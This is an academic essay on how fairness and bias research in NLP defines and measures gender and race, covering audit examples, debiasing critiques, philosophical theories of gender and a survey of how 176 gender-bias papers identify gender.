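A sorting rule limits what a study's results can mean, whether or not the rule deserves to be called a theory. A researcher who uses a database with two gender categories may not believe that gender is binary, but still cannot learn from that database alone how a system treats nonbinary people.

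The argument supports the modest conclusion that researchers should state which account of the group they are using, rather than the stronger one that they must first settle which account is correct. According to Jacobs and Wallach, some traditions in social science require a single understanding of a concept before anyone can validate a measure of it, while others require only that researchers say which understanding they are using. Jacobs and Wallach prefer the second requirement as more practical, since people often need to measure concepts whose meaning they dispute.

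Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, take a similar approach to fairness itself. They use a principle under which a system is fair if, for every level of claim d and any two groups s and s′,

F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

Here F is the distribution of b, the benefits and harms. Under the formula, people with equal claims should face the same prospects whichever group they belong to. The formula leaves open what gives someone a claim and which group differences should not matter. Truong and colleagues don't try to settle those questions, but want evaluators to state their answers so that others can discuss them. Someone still has to specify s, and if s is gender, that requires a rule for deciding who belongs to which group.

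### An audit in which the worst-served group disappears

The result of a bias audit can depend heavily on the rule for grouping people. In an invented example, an auditor counts how many job applications a program misreads, grouping the applicants first by how they describe themselves and then by their names.

| Rule | Group | People | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | Women | 100 | 20 | 20% |
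| Self-description | Men | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Self-description | Nonbinary people | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| First name | "Women" | 110 | 25 | 22.7% |
| First name | "Men" | 110 | 15 | 13.6% |

The name tool classifies every woman and man correctly. It counts ten of the nonbinary applicants as women and the other ten as men, and the program misreads five applications in each group of ten. The program therefore misreads half of the applications from nonbinary people, but the name-based results don't show this because they have no row for nonbinary applicants. An auditor who looked only at the gap between women and men, which falls from 10 points to 9.1, would think the choice of rule hardly mattered.

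Suppose the developer improves the program for women until it misreads only 10 of their 100 applications. Each name-based group now has 15 errors among 110 people, so the auditor would measure no gap and could report success. When people are grouped by self-description, however, the program still misreads nonbinary people's applications five times as often as anyone else's.

The near-constant gap also depends on the even split. If the tool put all 20 nonbinary applicants with the women, the rates would be 25% and 10%, a gap of 15 points. If it put them all with the men, the rates would be 20% and 16.7%, a gap of 3.3 points. If the auditor discarded all 20 because their names were ambiguous, the gap would be exactly 10 points again. The measured overall error rate would fall from 18.2% to 15% because the people the program served worst were no longer in the data.

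Real audits discard people in this way. *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, a comparison of three commercial tools, reports that accepting only confident predictions reduces mistakes among the names that get a label but leaves many more names unlabeled, especially those from Asian countries. It concludes that such choices greatly affect the gender disparities researchers find.

Self-description still gives uncertain results when groups are small. With 10 errors among 20 people, a 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 27% to 73%. Readers can see this uncertainty and ask for a larger sample, whereas the name-based results give them no reason to do so.

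*Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), a study of computer scientists, contains a case very like the invented one. It classified scholars' gender by combining a tool that uses names with people who judged photographs. When checked against a survey, the combined method misclassified none of the women, two of the men and all 15 nonbinary scholars. The people judging photographs had labelled three of the 15 as nonbinary, but the name tool was applied first and had already classed those three as women or men.

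The researchers could report these errors only because they had survey answers. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) argues that nobody can put reasonable bounds on the error of a name-based analysis in a new setting without asking people. It cites overall error rates from 4.6% to 86%, depending on the tool, so a good score in one setting is weak evidence of accuracy in another.

### What "change only the sex" means

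Many bias tests seem to avoid the problem because they don't sort people. A researcher swaps "he" for "she" in a text and checks whether the system's output changes. If nothing else differs, the change in output looks like the effect of gender alone.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that "change only the sex" is not a well-defined instruction. Their main example is a 1970s study of graduate admissions at Berkeley. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but within departments women did about as well as men, and sometimes slightly better. Women had more often applied to departments with many applicants for each place.

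An invented example shows how this can happen. One department accepts 60% of both the men and the women who apply, and 80 men and 20 women apply. Another accepts 20% of both, and 20 men and 80 women apply. Neither department treats women and men differently, yet together they accept 52 of the 100 men and 28 of the 100 women.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl analyses the case with a causal diagram. One arrow runs from sex to choice of department, another from department to admission, and a third directly from sex to admission. Pearl treats the direct arrow as discrimination. To measure it, a researcher holds the department fixed and imagines changing only the applicant's sex. The method assumes modularity, meaning each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that someone could alter without changing the others.

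Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex is separate from its supposed effects in this way, and compare it with being Catholic. Belief in the resurrection, Sunday Mass and the authority of the Pope are part of what Catholicism is, so a diagram that showed them as effects of being Catholic would mistake a constitutive relation for a causal one. If every Catholic replaced Sunday Mass with a Saturday service at a temple, modularity would imply that the rest of Catholicism and its effects on the world stayed the same. Similarly, they argue, people's association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in society. If we hold all such things fixed, it is unclear what remains to be changed.

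They add an argument about why discrimination is wrong. Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unfair, but it isn't the kind of wrong people object to in sex discrimination, because attached earlobes have no social meaning. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, the same rejection would be that kind of wrong. So a model that reduces sex to a bodily trait leaves out the reason for measuring discrimination.

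Suppose a CV says "he" throughout and mentions a fraternity and a men's rugby team. To test a hiring model for gender bias, a researcher could change only the pronouns, which produces an odd document, or could also change the fraternity to a sorority and the team to a women's team. Another researcher might change the sport too. Each version is "the same CV with a different gender" under some account of what gender includes, and the model may score them differently. In *Bias in Bios*, deleting names and pronouns left part of the gap between women and men in place, so the rest of a biography evidently also carries information related to gender.

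Swap tests are still useful under this argument. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an experimenter can alter one feature of one person and watch how a decision-maker responds. If a model lowers a CV's score when "he" becomes "she", it has responded to the pronoun, and an employer has good reason not to use the model. But an unchanged score doesn't prove that the model has no gender bias, since the model may still respond to the fraternity.

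Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want more than caution. They hold that no one can have a meaningful debate about fairness without first specifying what social groups are. Yet they don't explain how to decide which features constitute a group, and they even allow that papal infallibility might not be essential to Catholicism. Two people could accept the whole argument and still disagree about whether choosing a department is part of what sex means or an effect of it. Requiring them to agree first might delay fairness research indefinitely.

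### Race as a second case

Race raises the same problem as gender. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) distinguish several things "race" can mean: the identity people give in their own words, the box they tick on a form, the race others take them to be, the race they think others see, and physical features such as skin colour. A person's race can differ depending on which meaning is used.

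Hanna and colleagues adapt a table by the sociologist Wendy Roth that matches these meanings to research questions. How people identify themselves suits a study of voting, while the race others see in them suits a study of racial profiling, because police officers react to appearance. In housing discrimination, a landlord may also react to an accent or a surname. No single meaning suits every study, which counts against choosing one in advance.

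The choice of measure can change the findings. Hanna and colleagues cite Howell and Emerson, who compared five measures of race as predictors of social inequality and got different results from each. A five-category measure of self-identified race explained more of the variation in income, housing and health than the others. The comparison gave researchers a reason to prefer one measure for a particular purpose, but it didn't settle what race is.

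Membership can also depend on the outcome a researcher wants to explain. Hanna and colleagues cite other studies suggesting that people who lose their jobs or go to prison may become more likely to describe themselves as members of a darker-skinned group. A racial gap in unemployment could then partly reflect people changing how they report their race after losing work.

Even the field's best-known dispute relies on racial labels whose basis is unexplained. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, wrongly rated Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. The racial labels came from a county sheriff's office, and one of the journalists told Hanna and colleagues that he didn't know how the office had classified people. The labels could record officers' impressions, which might suit a study of how police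 treat people, or defendants' own answers, which might suit a different question. The finding may well be correct, but its exact meaning is uncertain because readers can't tell which kind of label was used.

Hanna and colleagues advise researchers to justify their categories and, if possible, to collect several measures of race. They do not recommend abandoning racial categories, because race affects people's lives even though societies created the categories.

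### What debiasing left behind

A measure of bias can contain an account of gender even if it involves no people. The debiasing method of Bolukbasi and colleagues represented gender as a single direction in an embedding and removed that direction from words that should be neutral. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that much gender bias remains after this step, even though the method works perfectly by its own definition.

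They took the 500 words that leaned most towards "he" in the original embedding and the 500 that leaned most towards "she". They then had a program sort the treated vectors into two clusters by similarity, without using the original leanings. The clusters matched those leanings for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before treatment. Guessing would give about 50%. The figure was 85.6% for a second method, by Zhao and colleagues, which confines gender information to one coordinate during training.

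Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. It correctly predicted the original gender leaning of 88.9% of them after debiasing with the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, and 96.5% with that of Zhao and colleagues. Men's and women's names also still differed significantly in their associations with career and family words.

Removing the gender direction from word embeddings hardly changes how close most words are to each other. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction can measure a word's association with gender but does not determine it. They worry that software trained on biased hiring decisions could still learn to prefer men by relying on words that never mention gender.

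In their experiment, the words that leaned most towards "she" included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and those that leaned most towards "he" included "rookie" and "training camp". A program could separate many of these by topic, with clothing and childbirth on one side and sport on the other. That separation could be leftover gender bias or just the meaning of the words, depending on which associations belong to gender. The experiment also took its labels from the original he/she direction, so it could test only how well a two-gender pattern survived.

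### Whether the theory has to come first

Gonen and Goldberg used better tests, not a theory of gender, to expose the flaw in debiasing. This supports the objection that it is a mistake to demand a finished theory first, because concepts and measures improve together. Wallach and colleagues agree that practical problems with an instrument often lead researchers to revise the definition.

Devinney and colleagues give an example from their own research on words associated with women, men and nonbinary people in news articles. The articles hardly mentioned nonbinary people, so the third category consisted mainly of words about mixed groups of women and men. The researchers recognized the problem because they had stated which groups they meant to study, and they noticed it early enough to collect other texts. A team that had asked only for "gendered words" might have accepted the result. Measurement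 therefore requires an account of gender that the results can contradict, though that account need not be final before measurement begins.

A second way to avoid theory is to let people describe themselves. Jacobs and Wallach consider self-reports ideal for group comparisons, and Devinney and colleagues endorse them as the gold standard for assigning gender to individuals. Self-description is also practical because researchers who disagree about what gender is can still agree to count people's answers.

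Even when people report their own gender, someone else has to write the question. *Much Ado About Gender* (2023) points out that many forms offer only two options, so people who describe themselves can still end up in the wrong category. Surveys are also impractical for some datasets. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* accepts that self-identification is the most valid way to measure identity but infers gender from names because its dataset is too large for a survey.

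Self-description can also be the wrong measure for a given harm. If an employer rejects a man because he looks like a woman to the employer, a count by self-description records the rejection under "men" and understates discrimination against women. And much of NLP concerns words and characters, such as the nurse in a generated story, that can't describe themselves.

Some results might hold under every reasonable account, which would make it unnecessary to choose between accounts. The invented audit contains one such result. Suppose the names remain correct for women and men, and the auditor tries every way of dividing the 20 nonbinary applicants between the two groups. The error rate for "women" never falls below the rate for "men". The two rates are equal, at 20 errors in 110, when the ten nonbinary applicants with errors are counted as men and the ten without errors as women. The auditor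 can therefore conclude that women do no better than men without deciding which group any nonbinary applicant belongs to.

This is a weakness in the strong conclusion. But the auditor had to spell out the alternatives to check them, and the result covers only the comparison between women and men. It doesn't extend to the claim that women are the worst-served group, which is false when gender is defined by self-description.

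Agreement between instruments is weaker evidence than this, because they can share an error. Pipal and colleagues tested tools that infer race from names, using voters in North Carolina, where the voter file records self-reported race. When researchers treated each tool's best guess as the voter's race, every tool understated the gap between white and Black voters in Democratic registration, by 36% to 65%, because wrong guesses mix the groups together and make them look more alike. The tools all detected a real gap, but their agreement would have been misleading as evidence of its size.

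The remaining objection is that people are being harmed now and can't wait for researchers to define their terms. Hanna and colleagues point out that serious problems are often evident before anyone compares racial groups. They cite a study of predictive policing in 13 US jurisdictions. In nine of them, the software used data that police had produced while under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. A city could stop using such software without first deciding how to measure race.

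In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) describe the process of carefully defining concepts as demanding, resource-intensive and often skipped, and test whether AI could help. They had o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, draft structured definitions of hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy. For each concept, an expert spent about 15 hours assessing the drafts and a version the team had adapted from published research. The most elaborate AI method scored 1 out of 5 for clarity on both concepts. The versions adapted from published research scored only 1 and 2, so the task is hard for people too. Because the study used one expert per concept and a model well behind today's best, it provides little evidence of how much AI could help now.

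The modest conclusion requires much less than a full definition of this kind. A sentence stating the rule of membership, such as "we grouped applicants by their answers to an open question about gender", takes a minute to write. Urgency is a good reason to act before measuring, but the rule is soon needed. A developer who hears complaints from nonbinary applicants can start repairing the program the same day. To check whether the repair worked, someone has to count the errors in nonbinary people's applications, which a tool that sorts everyone into women and men can't do.

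## Theories of gender and what each implies for measurement

The main theories of gender differ on cases that an audit has to record. Suppose a trans woman applies for a job with a CV that still has her old name, Daniel, and a screening program wrongly rejects her. On some theories the auditor should count the error under men, and on others under women.

### The folk model

In 2018, Os Keyes, who studied software that infers people's gender from photographs, called the view behind this software the "folk" understanding of gender. On this view, gender is binary (everyone is a man or a woman), immutable (nobody can change category) and physiological (outward physical characteristics decide the category). This view is convenient because it quickly classifies almost everyone and fits databases with two gender codes.

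Devinney and colleagues object to this model because intersex, trans and nonbinary people exist, and because many cultures recognise more than two genders. They add that people don't assign gender by examining bodies. Someone reading Daniel's CV sees only a name, guesses the body from the name and then the gender from the body. The model can also hurt women who are not trans. Hafner and colleagues point out that tying womanhood to the ability to conceive harms women who can't or don't want to become pregnant.

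### Women as adult human females

Most philosophers who have written on the question think "woman" names a social category, like "widow" or "police officer". Byrne (2020), in *Are women adult human females?*, argues that it names a biological one. He holds that, in any possible situation, someone is a woman if and only if they are an adult human female. Unlike the folk model, his definition does not depend on appearance or require every human to be male or female.

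Byrne perhaps finds the argument from words for animals most compelling. English has "doe", "hen" and "mare" for adult females of other species, so it would be astonishing if it had no such word for humans, and "woman" is the only candidate. He also points to Mitochondrial Eve, the most recent woman from whom all living people descend through their mothers. We know she was a woman without knowing anything about her social life. And when a French film shows a society in which men push the prams and women harass them in the street, viewers don't conclude that the men have become women.

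Trans people are the main counterexample. Several philosophers start from the premise that trans women are women and conclude that being female is not necessary for being a woman. Byrne replies that the premise is too controversial to assume without argument. But he admits that his own case also relies on premises he does not argue for, so each side starts from judgements the other rejects.

Dembroff, in *Escaping the Natural Attitude About Gender*, objects that Byrne assumes "woman" has one relevant meaning and picks examples that fit this assumption, though national newspapers often apply the word to trans women. Dembroff also doubts that biology separates women from girls. If the dividing line is sexual maturity, many fifteen-year-olds are women, but people rarely call them that. Byrne (2021), in *Gender Muddle*, rejects these criticisms. Heartsilver (2021), in *Deflating Byrne's "Are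 Women Adult Human Females?"*, argues that Byrne's case gives no reason to doubt that trans women are women.

In discussing intersex conditions, Byrne imagines people born without sex chromosomes, ovaries or testes who look and live like females. He doubts that they are women, but says others should treat them as women in nearly every situation. This distinction between what someone is and how others treat them matters for audits because discrimination concerns how people are treated.

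### Gender as social position

Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, asks what people need the concept of gender for. Her purpose is to fight injustice, and she is willing to revise the ordinary meaning of "woman" to serve it. On her definition, a person is a woman if and only if:

1. other people regularly observe or imagine that the person has bodily features they take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction;
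2. the dominant ideology of the society treats these features as a reason for the person to occupy a position that is in fact subordinate;
3. this plays a part in the person's systematic subordination.

Haslanger defines a woman as someone whom society subordinates because it presumes she has a female body, and a man as someone whom society privileges because it presumes he has a male body. The definition covers women in very different societies without claiming that they share a personality or a role. It also implies that someone can be a woman without having a female body, and that a female whom nobody subordinates is not a woman. Haslanger accepts this, and hopes that this subordination will end, so that there will still be females but no women.

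Jenkins (2016), in *Amelioration and Inclusion*, objects that Haslanger's definition excludes many trans women, including those whom everyone takes for men and those whom others see as men pretending to be women. It also excludes a trans woman whose community accepts her as a woman without regard to her body. Other people may subordinate her for being a woman, but she does not meet the first condition because her presumed anatomy plays no role. This last case is the most damaging to the definition because she suffers much the kind of treatment that Haslanger wanted to identify.

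The definition also creates a difficulty for measurement, because if subordination is part of being a woman, no study can discover that society subordinates women. A researcher can avoid this circularity by sorting people on the first condition alone and then testing whether a program adds to their disadvantage. First names suit this purpose because a recruiter who reads "Daniel" will presume a male body and act on that, although names are a poor guide to how people describe themselves. Haslanger also defines what it is to function as a woman in a particular context, and an applicant named Daniel does not function as one here, even if her friends see her as a woman.

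### Gender identity

Jenkins keeps a version of Haslanger's definition, which she calls "gender as class", and adds "gender as identity", which she considers equally important. A person has a female gender identity if their internal "map" is formed to guide someone classed as a woman through the social and material realities typical of that class. A nonbinary person's map is formed for neither the class of women nor the class of men. The map need not be conscious, and people need not obey the norms on it. For example, a woman who is happy with her hairy legs may still be aware that she is breaking a norm for women, while a man with equally hairy legs doesn't take the norm to apply to him.

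Some people who share Jenkins's aim of including trans people have criticized the map. Andler (2017), in *Gender Identity and Exclusion*, argues that the map makes the experience of people who are not trans the model for everyone. Buck Angel, a trans man, first felt that his body did not match his gender, then came to reject the idea that a man needs a penis. According to Andler, Angel's map is no longer the one typical of people classed as men, so Jenkins's definition would not count him as a man.

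Barnes (2022), in *Gender without Gender Identity*, gives a different counterexample. The philosopher Eva Kittay describes her daughter Sesha, who has profound cognitive disabilities and can't speak, as a beautiful, loving and joyful woman. If having a gender requires understanding social norms and one's relation to them, Sesha probably has no gender. Barnes accepts that identifying as a woman is enough to be one, but denies that it is necessary. Bogardus makes the more basic objection that being a woman is different from identifying as one, whatever being a woman is.

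Kirk-Giannini combines the two approaches, holding that a person's gender depends on their gender identity if they have one, and otherwise on their social position. An auditor who followed this rule would use people's own answers, and would use others' perceptions only for people who have no gender identity. The auditor could not assume this of everyone who skipped the question, since someone who leaves it blank may still have a gender identity.

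Even a completed survey measures identity only indirectly. Jenkins accepts that a trans woman may have had a female gender identity for years before she began to call herself a woman. If Daniel's CV had come with a diversity form, she might have ticked "man" out of caution.

### Gender performativity

In *Gender Trouble* (1990), Judith Butler argues that gender is something people do rather than a fixed property they have. Repeated acts, including speech, create the shared categories and people's places in them. Introducing oneself with a name and pronouns is one such act. Butler also doubts that sex is a neutral foundation for gender, and asks whether it consists of anatomy, chromosomes or hormones. Butler suggests that sex may be as culturally constructed as gender.

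Butler's theory explains how ideas of masculinity can differ between societies and still feel natural within each. It does not imply that anyone can change gender by putting on a costume. Byrne discusses the writer Norah Vincent, who spent a year disguised as a man, and imagines her misreading Butler and wrongly concluding that her performance had made her a man.

One objection to Butler's theory of performativity is that it puts too much weight on language. Haslanger places her own account in materialist feminism, which accepts that language and culture matter but also stresses the material conditions of women's lives. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised another objection in *The Professor of Parody* (1999), arguing that Butler can't explain why it is good to subvert gender norms but bad to subvert norms of fairness. A researcher studying bias can therefore use performativity to examine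 how texts produce categories, but needs a separate moral standard to call the result harmful.

Devinney and colleagues choose performativity because language is part of how people perform gender and a main way they pass on stereotypes. They also note that a large collection of text records the production of gendered categories more than individual lives. They call the theory fruitful for research on gender bias but say other models are possible. Their reasons suggest that the theory suits the material, not that it is true. It suits a study of web text better than an audit of job applicants, and they recommend self-identification for individual people.

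### Gender together with race and class

Researchers often try to measure gender separately from race and class. Kimberlé Crenshaw, the legal scholar who introduced the term "intersectionality" in 1989, showed how this separation can hide discrimination. In one of her examples, Black women sued General Motors. The court would not let them combine race and sex in a single claim, and it found no sex discrimination because the company had hired women, although those women were white.

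The same thing can happen in an audit, as these invented figures show.

| Applicants | Number | Shortlisted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 450 | 225 | 50% |
| White women | 450 | 225 | 50% |
| Black men | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Black women | 50 | 10 | 20% |

An audit of gender alone finds that the program shortlists 50% of men and 47% of women, which looks like a minor gap. An audit of race alone finds that it shortlists 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants, which wrongly suggests that Black men are also at a disadvantage. The program shortlists white men, white women and Black men at the same rate of 50%, but only 20% of Black women, so the average gender gap is accurate for neither white nor Black applicants.

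On a modest reading, intersectionality requires researchers to report such combinations, which is compatible with every account of gender, including Byrne's. On a stronger reading, gender itself differs with race and class, so there is no separate effect of gender to isolate. Haslanger's account comes closer to the stronger reading. She treats being a woman as a general kind of position that takes different forms, and notes that in some American settings being a Black man marks someone as a target for police violence, so being male is no advantage there.

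Combining categories also makes each group smaller and its rate less certain. Fifty Black women are enough to show a clear gap here, but dividing them further by class or disability could leave too few people in each group to draw any conclusion.

### What each account would have a researcher count

The philosophers were not writing about language technology, so the last two columns of this table extend their accounts to it.

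| Account | Who counts as a woman | Suitable proxy | Example of gender bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folk model | Anyone with a visibly female body | Photos, first names, "she" | Women get worse results than men |
| Sex-based | Adult human females | Recorded sex | Females get worse results than males |
| Social position | People subordinated because others presume they have female bodies | The name or photo that a decision-maker sees | A program adds to the disadvantage of people perceived as female |
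| Identity | People with a female gender identity | Self-description | A program misgenders people or works worse for some identities |
| Performativity | No fixed membership, since repeated acts produce the category | Patterns across many texts | Output makes some genders seem abnormal or impossible |

An auditor would record Daniel's rejection under men on the first two accounts and, in the context of this application, on the third. On the identity account, the auditor would record it under women. Performativity does not determine where to record it, but a researcher could study how the program's treatment of the name helps maintain the two categories.

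The first four accounts classify most applicants the same way. For example, all four put a rejected applicant called Lisa in the same group if she is female, calls herself a woman and is seen as one. A large gap between women and men will therefore often appear under any of the four, but findings about trans and nonbinary people depend heavily on which one a researcher uses.

### Gender in people and gender in language

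Social gender, the subject of these theories, differs from the gender of words. Cao and Daumé, in their 2020 paper on coreference, separate social gender from three kinds of linguistic gender:

- Grammatical gender is a class of nouns that determines the form of other words, such as articles.
- Lexical gender is part of a word's meaning, as in "mother".
- Referential gender is the gender a speaker expresses when referring to someone, often with a pronoun.

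The German noun *das Mädchen* ("the girl") is grammatically neuter, because every noun with the suffix *-chen* is neuter, but its meaning is female. A speaker may refer back to the girl with *es* ("it"), which agrees with the noun, or *sie* ("she"), which fits the meaning, but we can't infer from either pronoun how the child would describe their own gender.

The German noun *die Person* ("the person") is grammatically feminine and takes the pronoun *sie* even when the person is a man, so a researcher who took *sie* as evidence of a woman would count some men as women. English pronouns are a better proxy for gender because they usually follow what the speaker believes the person's gender to be, but Devinney and colleagues caution that people who share a pronoun don't all share a gender.

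The linguist Lauren Ackerman argued in 2019 that the gender a listener has in mind for someone can differ from the person's own. A study of social position needs to measure something close to this conceptual gender, since a recruiter acts on an impression of an applicant's gender. Word meanings also depend on context. "Beard" usually suggests a man, but in slang it can mean a woman whom a gay man dates to hide his sexuality.

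### "He gave birth"

Swapping the gendered words in test or training data turns "she gave birth" into "he gave birth". Devinney and colleagues found that Zhang and colleagues (2020) called the swapped sentence "meaningless", Sun and colleagues (2019) called it "nonsensical", and Kocijan and colleagues (2020) treated it as biologically inaccurate.

On the identity account, the sentence can be literally true, because some trans men give birth. It can also be true on Haslanger's account, if other people regularly take the father for male and privilege him for it. They may stop while he is visibly pregnant, and then he does not function as a man in those settings. On the performative account, calling the sentence meaningless is one of the acts that make such a father hard to imagine.

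Byrne's thesis implies instead that the father would count as a woman. That makes "a man gave birth" false but not meaningless, since people have to understand a sentence before they can judge it false. The thesis is also about who is a woman, not which pronoun to use, so someone who accepts it can still call the father "he". Even a defender of the folk model can understand the sentence and object only to the pronoun. "He gave birth" is also an ordinary description of a male seahorse, which carries its young in a pouch and then releases them.

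So none of the accounts supports calling the sentence "meaningless" or "nonsensical". They are all consistent with the sentence being rare, and a language model is not biased just because it gives a rare sentence a low probability. But a system should still be able to process it. In "The new parent was exhausted because he had given birth that morning", a coreference system should link "he" to the parent, whatever its developers think gender is.

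The accounts could still lead to different training data. A developer who wants the data to match current usage would keep "he gave birth" rare, while one who wants the model to be able to represent a wider range of genders has a reason to add more examples of the phrase.

### Ovarian and prostate cancer

When Bolukbasi and colleagues removed stereotypes from word embeddings, they tried to keep associations they considered appropriate. One was the analogy "she is to ovarian cancer as he is to prostate cancer". It seems harmless compared with the analogy that pairs women with homemaking, because it reflects anatomy rather than a prejudice about jobs.

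Hafner and colleagues object that the analogy "she is to ovarian cancer as he is to prostate cancer" confuses sex characteristics with linguistic gender. A trans man may have ovaries and use "he", and a trans woman may have a prostate and use "she". On the identity and social-position accounts, a person's pronouns don't determine which of these cancers they can get. On a performative account, the analogy is one of many repeated links that make gender appear to follow from anatomy.

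The analogy fits the folk model best. A defender of the sex-based account can accept that ovarian cancer affects females, but must also assume that "she" always refers to a female. The pairing is also anatomically odd because, as Devinney and colleagues point out, ovaries and prostates are not equivalent body parts. The male counterparts of the ovaries are the testes.

The statistical association is real and sometimes useful. Suppose that among 1,000 records of ovarian cancer, 995 use "she" and five use "he". A program that predicts "she" is right 99.5% of the time, but if it treats "he" as a data error, it may discard the other five patients' diagnoses. A medical program should check which organs a patient has, whatever account of gender its developers accept. This would also help a woman who has had her ovaries removed.

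### One theory or several

Some of these accounts conflict less than they seem to. Haslanger says other definitions may suit other concerns. Byrne sees no conflict between his thesis and her original proposal, because he describes the existing meaning of "woman", while she proposed a new one for a particular purpose. Barnes (2019), in *Gender and Gender Terms*, argues that a theory can explain gender as a social system without saying who counts as a woman. A researcher could therefore explain a hiring gap by social position and still group applicants by how they describe themselves.

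This supports choosing a measure of gender by its purpose, as with measures of race. A study of how recruiters react to CVs needs perceived gender, a study of whether a chatbot uses people's correct pronouns needs self-description, and a study of disease may need data on organs or recorded sex. But the choice doesn't resolve every disagreement, since Byrne and Jenkins can't both be right about whether a trans woman is a woman in the ordinary sense of the word. A researcher can leave that question open by reporting results for "applicants who described themselves as women" or "applicants with names that recruiters read as female".

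The freedom to choose a definition also creates risks. A team could try several definitions and report the one with the smallest gap, unless it commits to one before seeing the results. It could also mix definitions by accident, for instance by grouping a company's applicants by self-description and comparing them with labour statistics based on recorded sex. Someone also has to choose the purpose the definition serves, and Jenkins points out that the definition can only be as good as that purpose, so a team that never considers trans people's needs will probably choose a definition that overlooks them.

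### An official definition

On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Defending Women from Gender Ideology Extremism and Restoring Biological Truth to the Federal Government*, that set a single definition of sex for the US government's own use. It defines sex as an immutable classification as male or female, based on whether a person belongs at conception to the sex that produces the large or the small reproductive cell. It defines women as adult human females, as Byrne does, but goes further than Byrne by classifying everyone as male or female and by using the definition to govern how agencies treat people.

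The order states that gender identity does not provide a meaningful basis for identification. It directs agencies to use "sex" instead of "gender" in their policies. Forms that require a person's sex must offer only "male" and "female" and must not ask about gender identity. These rules limit what researchers can learn from federal data, even if they reject the order's definition. Legal challenges have had mixed results. In June 2025 a federal judge in California barred the government from enforcing some of the order's funding conditions against a group of nonprofits. In November 2025 the Supreme Court allowed the State Department to apply the definition to passports while a lawsuit continued. The order was still in force at the end of 2025.

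## How gender-bias papers define and identify gender

Many researchers who measure gender bias in NLP don't say which account of gender they rely on, so readers have to infer it from the methods. Devinney and colleagues did this for 176 papers, recording what each team wrote about gender and what evidence it used to assign a gender to a person or a word.

### What the survey counted

In June and July 2020, the survey team collected 126 papers. Of these, 115 came from the bibliography of the 2020 survey by Blodgett and colleagues and had gender as their focus or a running example. The other 11 came from the bibliography of a paper on dialogue systems. In September 2021, the team searched three databases for papers on gender bias from 2020 and 2021 and found 90. It discarded five that were duplicates or off topic, then randomly selected 50 of the remaining 85.

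For each paper, the team asked whether the researchers discussed a theory of gender, whether that theory came from outside NLP, and how it connected to their measure of bias. If the researchers discussed no theory, the team tried to infer one from the method. A paper could receive several codes.

| Code | Meaning | 2020 round (126 papers) | 2021 round (50 papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Considers only men and women | 118 | 41 |
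| Underspecified | Never clearly defines gender, though the method implies a rough definition | 62 | 24 |
| Undefined | Gives no definition, and the method implies none | 7 | 2 |
| Essentialist | Claims a fundamental difference between women and men | 12 | 1 |
| Social construct | Acknowledges that gender varies or is a social construction | 2 | 4 |
| Trans-inclusive | Covers trans people in both theory and method | 1 | 7 |
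| Nonbinary-inclusive | Covers more than two genders in both theory and method | 1 | 4 |

In the survey's 2020 round, 93.6% of papers treated gender as binary. Across both rounds, 159 of 176 papers did, or 90%.

Fewer papers failed to define gender, but they were still a narrow majority in both rounds. Underspecified and undefined papers together made up 69 of 126 (55%) in the 2020 round and 26 of 50 (52%) in the 2021 round. The standard for passing was also low, since Devinney and colleagues describe many of the discussions that passed as shallow and without citations.

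The binary share for 2020 is higher if the seven undefined papers are left out. They did not count as binary because the team couldn't tell how many genders the researchers had in mind. Of the remaining 119 papers, 118 were binary, and the exception was Cao and Daumé's paper on coreference.

For 2021, the team says all nine papers without the binary code were inclusive, at least in theory. But two of the 50 papers were undefined, so at most seven can have been inclusive if the team applied the same rule as before. More than half of the inclusive papers also struggled to put the theory into practice, for example because their data included few nonbinary people.

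The share of papers that treated gender as binary fell from 94% to 82%, a larger drop than chance would usually produce, but the two rounds are not strictly comparable. The 2020 papers came mostly from a bibliography on bias in general, and 49 of the 126 used gender only as an example. The 2021 papers came from a search for "gender", which probably favoured researchers who had thought more about it. The share of papers that left gender underspecified hardly changed.

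### Whose gender a study needs

Some studies need the gender of the people who wrote a text, and others need the gender of the people it describes. A researcher testing whether a hiring tool rejects women's cover letters needs to know which applicants are women. Applicants can state their own gender, and a wrong label misgenders a real person. A researcher testing whether news stories describe women as emotional usually has only the evidence in the text, such as the word "she".

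It also matters whether the study is about individuals or groups. A researcher who compares what a language model associates with 50 women's names and 50 men's names does not label any actual person, but one who uses the same names to count how many women wrote conference papers assigns a gender to every author.

In *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing*, Larson (2017) advises treating self-identification as the gold standard for an individual's gender, but researchers seldom followed this advice. The survey lists only one paper, from the 2021 round, that used authors' self-identification as its proxy. Researchers relied much more on the proxies below.

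| Proxy | 2020 round | 2021 round | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 34 | 18 | A pronoun reveals a person's gender |
| Word lists | 31 | 15 | Each listed word belongs to one gender |
| Word pairs | 26 | 9 | The two words differ only in gender |
| First names | 21 | 8 | Everyone with a name has the gender most common for it |
| Annotators' labels | 12 | 6 | Other people can tell someone's gender |
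| Photographs labelled by people | 3 | 1 | A person's appearance reveals their gender |
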